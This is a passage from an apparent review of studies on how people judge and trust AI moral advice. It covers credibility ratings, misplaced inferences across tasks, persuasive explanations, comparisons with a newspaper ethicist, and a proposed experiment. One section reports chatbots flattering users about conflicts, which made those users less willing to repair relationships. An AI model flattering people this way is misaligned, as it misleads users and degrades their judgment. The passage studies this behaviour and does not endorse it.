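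Landrum and colleagues also included a question with a moral side, in which a woman asks whether to freeze her eggs. One version of the answer favored starting a family and conceiving naturally, another stressed a woman's freedom to choose, and a third kept to the medical facts. Their average credibility ratings were 3.06, 3.34 and 3.42, respectively. Participants' voting preferences did not significantly affect these ratings, which is some evidence against the idea that people simply believe advice that suits their politics. Participants also did not see the AI advisers as less politically biased than the nurse.

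This is closer to moral advice than speed dating is, but participants were judging answers given to a fictional patient, and nobody had to act on them. Participants also saw only one answer to each question and had no record of the adviser's earlier answers.

### Carrying trust from one field to another

When people do see earlier answers, they have to decide which new questions those answers bear on. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked for the estimate again. They collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks, on subjects from law to logic puzzles.

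For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. They should learn little about a model's arithmetic, for instance, from its answer to a question about a television comedy. Vafa and colleagues therefore focused on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. People's inferences were regular enough for a small language model to predict. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, the model could tell which was which about 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one (46% against 32%, on average).

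One of the mistaken inferences was about morality. After people saw a model correctly answer that the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume based morality on sympathy, they were more confident that it could say which of two people had done something clearly wrong, one who stabbed a man in the heart or one who took away his son's games for skipping school. The model, Llama 2, got this second question wrong. Llama 2 is old, and current systems would be unlikely to fail so badly. But the inference is understandable, because a human who can explain Hume's ethics could certainly answer the second question.

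Vafa and colleagues show how such inferences can make a better system worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at the simpler single-variable calculus. A user correctly concludes that the first model is good only for arithmetic, uses it only for that, and always gets right answers. She sees the second model solve some multivariable calculus problems and concludes that it can do all three. If she gives it equal numbers of each kind of problem, a third of its answers will be wrong.

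The researchers looked for this effect by comparing eight models with people's predicted expectations. GPT-4 matched the expectations best for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. It came last for very cautious users, who would rely on a model only if they were 99% sure it was right. Scores for the cautious users ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, so the ranking deserves little weight. The result is still evidence against assuming that a more capable model is automatically safer for users.

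Elga argued that using someone's skill at mathematics to judge their ethics requires a view about which abilities go together. The survey by Vafa and colleagues suggests that people readily apply such views to language models, and that they learned some of them from dealing with other people. That is a reason to expect laypeople to overrate a strong record on checkable tasks as evidence of moral judgment. Vafa and colleagues did not test this directly, because they used only questions with agreed answers, and the moral questions were as easy as the one about the stabbing.

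### What a confident answer conveys

A user might avoid these inferences by judging each answer separately, by how sure the system seems. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 American participants 40 questions each, with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the answers were often wrong.

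The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, predicted fairly well whether their answers were right. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher probability about 75% to 78% of the time. When people judged from the models' normal explanations, the corresponding figure was 59% or 60%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic judged the answers no better than those who didn't.

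In another set of trials, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin with a statement that they were "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". People were more confident in the answers when the stated certainty was higher. They were also more confident when the explanations were longer, although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A user who asks for moral advice may therefore trust five paragraphs more than one, without having any better reason to.

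Steyvers and colleagues then looked at the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, with "not sure" used when the probability was low. In these trials people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy. This is encouraging because developers could make their systems express confidence this way. But people also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and those answers did not become more accurate.

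The woman would be better off in one respect, because she has some moral judgment of her own to use when the system's answer is worded as uncertain. But matching the wording to the model's probabilities helped people only because those probabilities were a good guide to whether its answers were correct. On a moral question, the probabilities might instead reflect what most people would say, and she could easily mistake a popular answer for one that is probably right.

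### Explanations that persuade

Moral advice usually comes with reasons, and a person who can't use a track record may feel she can at least judge the reasons. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how well people judge reasons when they know something about a subject but can't solve the problem themselves. They gave each of 125 high school graduates eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. An AI system had answered half of them correctly and half incorrectly. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

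Everyone saw the system's answer, and one group saw nothing else. Others also saw the "reasoning trace", the text that the model had generated before answering, or a summary of it. Two more groups saw explanations that a different model had written afterward, with arguments either only for the answer or both for and against it. The last column of the table gives the likelihood ratio for a person's acceptance of an answer, calculated from the two columns before it.

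| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

All of these ratios are low, so in every group, being convinced by an answer one can't check was weak evidence that the answer was right. Even in the best group, a person who began at even odds and then accepted the answer should have been only about 59% confident that it was right.

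The figures from Palod and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, although by only four points for the wrong ones. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong answers, so it helped. People who saw only the answer did worst, since 47% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

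The other conclusion, that arguments on both sides work best, is plausible but uncertain. People who saw both sides accepted 47% of the wrong answers, compared with 54% for people who saw no explanation. Each figure is based on only about 100 judgments, so a gap of this size could easily arise by chance.

More worryingly, participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, even though a different model had written those arguments after the answer already existed. They said the same of only 56.5% of the full traces. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but correctly judged whether it was right only 56% of the time. The woman may likewise feel that the system's reasons show how it reached its verdict, when they show only that it can write a good case for that verdict.

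Palod and colleagues also describe a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and others that used general knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether right or wrong, but people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. This gives some support to looking for contradictions in a system's moral advice, since ordinary people can apparently use contradictions they notice.

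It is also easy to ask for arguments on both sides of a moral question, but this may not work in the same way. When an answer to a physics problem is wrong, the argument for it must contain a mistake, and someone who remembers school physics has a chance of finding it. But the arguments for keeping the promise and for breaking it might both be free of mistakes. The woman asked the system because she couldn't decide which of two good reasons mattered more, and she would still have to decide that.

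## Experiments and field studies of people receiving AI moral advice

Researchers who study AI moral advice usually have no set of correct answers to check it against, so they ask participants how useful or trustworthy the advice seems, or measure whether people change their minds after reading it.

### Before and after reading the advice

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The Ethicist advice column in *The New York Times*. They used 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have learned Appiah's answers. They also gave the model one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that people would not simply be choosing between writing styles.

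In a 2023 pilot, 100 laypeople, 69 MBA students and 17 experts (academics and clergy) judged the advice without knowing who or what had written it. Some participants rated single pieces of advice from 1 to 7, and the two advisers scored about the same. Others read both pieces and picked the more useful one, choosing GPT-4's in 57% of cases overall. The figure was 59.6% for laypeople, 55.5% for experts and 51.3% for MBA students, and only the laypeople's preference was clearly different from an even split.

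The experts' choices would be the most informative, since experts are the least likely to miss a flaw in the reasoning, but only 11 experts made these choices. The 95% confidence interval for how often such experts would pick GPT-4 runs from about 34% to 75%, so experts in general might prefer either Appiah or GPT-4.

Meincke and colleagues then divided 642 people recruited online into three groups and gave each person five of the dilemmas.

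| What people saw | What they had to choose | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | The adviser they would prefer | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with sources named | The more useful advice | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, with sources hidden | The more useful advice | 46.3% | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that people become much less averse to AI moral advice once they see how good it is. But they acknowledge that the two groups were asked different questions. Someone can find ChatGPT's answer more useful and still prefer to ask a person, perhaps because a person can be held to account or has lived through something similar. We can't tell how much of the 19-point drop came from reading the advice and how much from the change in question.

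The second and third groups answered the same question about the same advice, so comparing them fairly tests the effect of naming the source. Naming it lowered the share of choices favoring the AI's advice by about seven percentage points. When people knew the sources, they rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's on the seven-point scale. When they didn't know, they rated it 0.11 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. People in the third group found Appiah's advice more useful in 46.3% of choices. Meincke and colleagues describe this figure as remaining aversion to algorithms, but it can't be, because these people didn't know which advice came from an algorithm.

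A novice who can't tell which of two answers is better has some reason to favor the one from a professional ethicist, so the seven-point effect isn't necessarily prejudice.

In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read the AI's advice favored the AI less than people who had read no advice. These dilemmas were less emotional than the rest; one was about moving someone's unattended beach gear. Appiah told the readers clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. The comparison is small and unplanned, but it suggests that declining to take a side doesn't reliably make people favor an AI system.

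### Other comparisons with human advisers

Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) also compared an AI system, GPT-4o, with Appiah on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 Americans rated the AI's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about as nuanced. Nobody told them that an AI had written some of the advice, though they could often tell when asked. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of Appiah's columns may have appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model might have learned from his answers.

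In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's moral explanations with those of undergraduates. In a moral Turing test, people try to tell a machine's answers from a human's and also judge which are better. The researchers asked 68 students to explain why ten acts were or were not wrong, and selected the best answer for each act. Then 286 American adults compared these answers with GPT-4's, believing that people had written them all.

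Participants compared ten pairs of answers, each with one by GPT-4 and one by a student, and favored GPT-4 on seven of ten qualities. Its lead was larger for intelligence than for moral character. On average, they picked GPT-4's answer as the more intelligent about three more times than the student's, compared with 1.5 more times for trustworthiness, 1.2 for virtue and zero for compassion. When they learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 80% of them identified it correctly more than half the time.

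The acts included robbing someone at gunpoint, punching a pizza delivery boy and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Most people already know that armed robbery is wrong, so the participants were mostly comparing how well two writers explained a verdict they already accepted. Explaining a verdict well is a different skill from reaching the right one in a hard case.

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) used 60 scenarios, some much harder than others. In a trolley case, someone can save five people by diverting a runaway trolley toward one person. In a more personal version, they would have to push that person off a bridge. The researchers collected verdicts and reasons from 30 people and from two old models in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family (Qian works at Google DeepMind). They then asked 230 other people whether they agreed with each response and whether a human or an AI had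 written it.

People correctly identified whether a response came from a human or an AI 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one. In the personal dilemmas, they agreed with the newer model more than with other humans. But they agreed less with responses they believed came from an AI, whether or not they were right.

Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. They may be right, but people who find a response wrong may instead conclude from this that a machine wrote it. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the same people judged both the response and its source. The preference for the newer model is also hard to interpret, because half of the agreement score came from whether people shared its verdict. In the personal dilemmas, the newer model approved of harming someone even less often than people did, so participants who also disapproved would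 have agreed with it for that reason alone.

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI advisers even when the advice was identical. According to the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, people trusted an AI less when it gave utilitarian advice, such as harming one person to save several, and expected AI to give such advice more often than humans. That expectation would have been wrong about Garcia and colleagues' models, which were no more utilitarian than the human participants.

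According to Digital Journal, Myers and Everett also found that people who agreed with an AI adviser's decision still expected to disagree with the adviser in the future. This is reasonable after one decision. If people still expected to disagree after agreeing with 50 decisions, a good track record would do little to make them trust an AI system.

| Study | AI adviser | Human comparison | Did people know the source? | Result |
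|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues | GPT-4 | Appiah | One group did | About equally useful when sources were hidden |
| Dillion and colleagues | GPT-4o | Appiah | No | AI rated higher, except for nuance |
| Aharoni and colleagues | GPT-4 | Selected student answers | Not while rating quality | AI rated higher on seven of ten qualities |
| Garcia and colleagues | Two GPT-3.5 models | 30 ordinary people | They had to guess | Less agreement with responses people took to be AI |
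| Myers and Everett | An adviser described as AI | An adviser described as human | Yes | Human trusted more for the same advice |

### What a favorable rating is worth

These ratings don't measure whether the advice was correct. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thinks it is wrong to assume that online workers' quick judgments are more reliable than Appiah's considered ones. A hurried reader may reject an answer because it is unfamiliar, even if a philosopher took days to reach it. Similarly, the woman with the promise would learn little if 900 people had rated her system's answer as unhelpful. She would know that it was unpopular, which she could have guessed, but not whether it was wrong.

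Style probably explains part of the AI systems' advantage. In Aharoni and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4's answers were 25% longer than the students', and 70% of participants said they had noticed a difference in length. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the higher ratings to style. Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive words than Appiah, which explained some but not all of its higher ratings.

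Garcia and colleagues tested style directly by having a model shorten one system's responses and add typing errors. People then found it harder to identify the AI, and in the personal dilemmas they no longer favored it. But the rewritten responses came from the older model, which people had not clearly favored in the first place, so this is not strong evidence that they had preferred the AI for its polish. In the original responses, neither length nor typing errors predicted whether people agreed. Meincke and colleagues' results also count against explaining everything by style, because GPT-4 did as well as Appiah while imitating his writing.

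Agreement may explain more. When Meincke and colleagues wrote to Appiah about their results, Appiah suggested that the AI was persuasive and that its broad training had helped it find a "cultural average", as Knowledge at Wharton reports. An adviser that gives the average answer will please more readers than one who sometimes reaches an unusual conclusion. A simple calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose two advisers reach the same verdict in 80% of cases, and readers then choose between them evenly. In the other 20%, the AI gives the more popular verdict and 85% of readers prefer it. The AI's share of choices is:

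0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 57%

That is the figure from the pilot, and the AI could have reached it even if the unpopular verdict was right every time. The 80% and 85% are invented, so this shows only that popularity alone could produce the result.

People also seem to infer good moral judgment from a system's manner. For *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 758 people who imagined taking dilemmas to a chatbot. Those who found chatbots more likeable or more intelligent also thought them more moral. The survey can't show which impression came first. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett warn against assuming that a more intelligent system must be more moral.

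The tone that earns an AI system the best ratings may depend on the question. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which people generally trusted a warm chatbot more when little was at stake. When the stakes were high, they credited a competent-sounding one with more moral capacity, particularly if it recommended a difficult trade-off. A developer could therefore raise a system's ratings by matching its tone to the question, without changing its verdicts.

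High ratings can also hide errors that would be obvious if several answers were compared. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that language models favored inaction more strongly than people did and, unlike people, tended to answer "no". Suppose one user asks whether to keep a promise, and another in the same situation asks whether to break it. The system says no to both and gives sensible reasons each time. Both users might rate the advice highly, although at least one of them got the wrong answer.

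People notice absurd or cruel advice, so high ratings from many readers are still evidence that a system rarely gives such advice on questions like those in the study. Ask Delphi's first public users found bad answers by noticing that they were absurd or cruel. Ratings from experts who don't know the source could rule out subtler mistakes, but a study would need far more than 11 experts. Ratings are least useful for choosing between two sensible answers, which is usually the choice people want advice on.

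### When a bad record made no difference

People may follow an adviser's recommendations even when they say they distrust it. In an experiment published in 2022, participants considered AI less morally trustworthy than human experts but more capable, and they accepted its recommendations more often than the experts'. They held the AI less responsible than a human expert and assigned some of the responsibility to the people who program and sell such systems.

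Landes and colleagues found a similar split in three experiments with British participants. The first had 189 participants and used six everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote advice for both sides. The researchers told some people that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, an invented adviser with a doctorate in philosophy. People rated Shields as more reliable, but the advice shifted their answers about equally under either name.

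Their next experiment, with 490 people, comes closest of any of these studies to testing track records. Participants first gave their view on a dilemma, then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI by asking it about problems of their own choosing. Landes and colleagues had instructed the chatbot to give half of them useless advice. When one person asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the useless version at −33 and the useful version at 38.

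Everyone then read ordinary, sensible-sounding advice on the original dilemma, apparently from the same chatbot, and answered again. Some people were advised to do the selfish thing and others the unselfish thing. The two kinds of advice pushed answers about 24 points apart on a 100-point scale among people who had used the good version, and about 29 points apart among those who had used the bad version.

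The chatbot with the terrible record was slightly more persuasive, though the difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 points in favor of the terrible record to about 5 points in favor of the good one, which limits how much a good record could have helped. If people had been using the record to decide how far to follow the chatbot, a record this bad should have reduced their reliance by much more than 5 points.

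People who follow an unreliable adviser may simply be persuaded by good reasons, which they can recognize without trusting the adviser. Landes and colleagues tested this with 663 people, all of whom read advice to do the selfish thing. One group got a recommendation with good reasons, and another got a recommendation followed only by a neutral summary of the dilemma. Both groups moved toward the recommendation, by about eight points on average, and the good reasons made no significant difference. A third group read absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply, and moved about seven points away from the recommendation.

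Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to advice if it seems good enough, regardless of the adviser's past performance or whether it gives reasons. This fits the results, but other explanations are possible. The neutral summary mentioned both prices, so it already contained the main reason for selling online, and people may have weighed that reason again for themselves. The study also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the eight points might come from a second chance to think.

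The finding about the bad record doesn't depend on how we explain the effect of the reasons, but it is limited by the kind of record used, which consisted of silly answers to practical questions. Participants may have decided that the chatbot had recovered when it started making sense. After the final advice, their average rating of the bad version's quality rose from −33 to about zero. They might have reacted differently to a chatbot whose earlier moral advice had been fluent but wrong, but only if they recognized that it was wrong.

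People may not know that an adviser has influenced them. In the last experiment, most people said the chatbot had not affected their answers. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes another study in which a language model's advice influenced people more than they realized. A survey asking how much people trust AI moral advice will therefore probably underestimate how much they rely on it.

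### After people act on the advice

In these experiments, people answered questions about fictional dilemmas, and their answers had no real consequences for them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tracked people for longer in a randomized trial with more than 2,000 participants. About three-quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o later said they had followed its advice. After two to three weeks, participants who had received advice had no higher well-being than those who had only had a casual conversation with a chatbot.

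This is discouraging for Riaz's proposal to judge an adviser by how people's lives go. The advice may still have been good, since much good advice has only a small effect on a person's happiness, but small effects are hard to detect. If people who followed one adviser ended up a tenth of a standard deviation happier than people who followed another, a trial would need about 1,570 people per adviser to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No layperson can observe that many, so the woman would learn almost nothing about the system from how a few friends fared after using it.

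The trial also covered personal advice in general. The user's well-being is a poor measure of the quality of moral advice. For example, the nurse who reported a surgeon lost her job for it.

A person who instead judges advice by whether she still approves of it later can be misled by flattery. Chatbots often tell users that they have behaved well. In experiments by the computer scientist Myra Cheng and others, people who got such answers about a conflict became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

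If people rate advisers by how much they approve of the advice, a flattering chatbot will have a better track record than a less flattering one, even if it has made them worse at judging their own conduct. Later events may not correct the record. Someone who is told she doesn't need to apologize to her brother, and never does, won't find out how he would have responded. If he stops calling, she may take this as proof that the chatbot was right about him.

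A simple improvement would be to ask the other people involved. If the brother, without knowing what the chatbot recommended, also thinks she treated him fairly, his approval is better evidence than hers, because the chatbot was not talking to him. He has his own interests, so his opinion can't settle the matter. But if an adviser's recommendations regularly satisfy the people who asked for them and dismay everyone else, the adviser is probably flattering the people who asked.

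### Who asks for moral advice

Most people say they are reluctant to ask a chatbot what is right. Aharoni and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to consider doing so, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), and the average was 2.38. Participants also thought it fairly unlikely that a computer would ever surpass a human in moral intelligence. In the first group of Meincke and colleagues' main experiment, people preferred ChatGPT to a human expert for about a quarter of the dilemmas.

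Records of actual use support the same conclusion. Landes and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of ChatGPT conversations, in which only about 2% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, as evidence that people rarely turn to it for moral advice. But 2% of ChatGPT's messages is still a very large number, and counting messages by topic misses much of the moral advice people receive. For example, someone who asks how to tell her father that he is moving into a nursing home is asking for help with wording. If the chatbot suggests that she first consider whether he has to go, it gives her moral advice she did not ask for.

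The reluctance matters for interpreting the experiments, because researchers give advice to every participant, while people outside the laboratory choose whether to ask for it. Those who ask may trust chatbots more than the average participant, have fewer friends to consult, or have already decided and want support. Any of these could change how much the advice affects them. The people in Meincke and colleagues' experiment were also judging letters that strangers had sent to a newspaper, whereas a person with a problem of her own knows far more about it than the chatbot does and cares much more about the answer.

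### An experiment with a scored moral record

No study described here gave people a scored record of an adviser's moral answers. Landes and colleagues showed people earlier answers without marking them right or wrong, though the bad ones were bad enough to recognize easily without marks. We therefore don't know how laypeople would respond if told that a system had been right in 36 of 40 moral cases.

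An experiment could find out, but it would be difficult to find moral cases that have a defensible answer key and are still hard enough for people to want advice. Researchers could use cases in which the answer depends on an easily overlooked fact, like the case of the son who sits up every night. They could ask a varied panel to discuss each case at length, then keep those on which the panel ended up nearly unanimous but ordinary people, answering alone and quickly, often disagreed with it. The panel could still be wrong, so participants should be told that it set the answer key.

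Each participant would first see an adviser's verdicts on 40 cases, with the panel's marks. Researchers would randomly assign participants to one of these groups:

- The adviser was right in 36 of the 40 moral cases.
- The adviser was right in 24 of them.
- The adviser solved 36 of 40 programming problems, and participants see nothing about its moral verdicts.
- Participants see the moral verdicts from the first group, but without marks.

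Participants would then judge new moral cases, read the adviser's advice and judge the cases again. The adviser's accuracy on the new cases should match its moral record (90% or 60%), because otherwise people who relied on the record sensibly would do no better. Advisers in the programming group should include both good and bad moral judges, so that trusting them all equally would be a mistake. All the advice should have the same length and tone.

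The main result would be how often people accepted right and wrong advice, since trust ratings were a poor guide to what Landes and colleagues' participants did. If people used the records well, they would follow the adviser that scored 36 out of 40 more often than the one that scored 24, and would not treat the programming record as if it were a moral one. If each person judged one new case, researchers would need about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60%.

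The researchers could also vary who marked the verdicts, telling some participants that the panel had done it and others that the company selling the system had. If both groups trusted the system equally, publishing moral scores could do harm, because any developer could mark its own system generously and be believed.

Finally, the researchers could add a few cases on which the panel remained divided, such as the woman's promise to her father. They could not score the advice on these cases, so they could measure only how far people extended their trust from settled cases to contested ones. A person who had seen 36 correct verdicts might reasonably extend some trust. To judge how much would be reasonable, the researchers would need to know whether advisers who do well on settled moral questions also do well on contested ones, and the panel could not tell them that.
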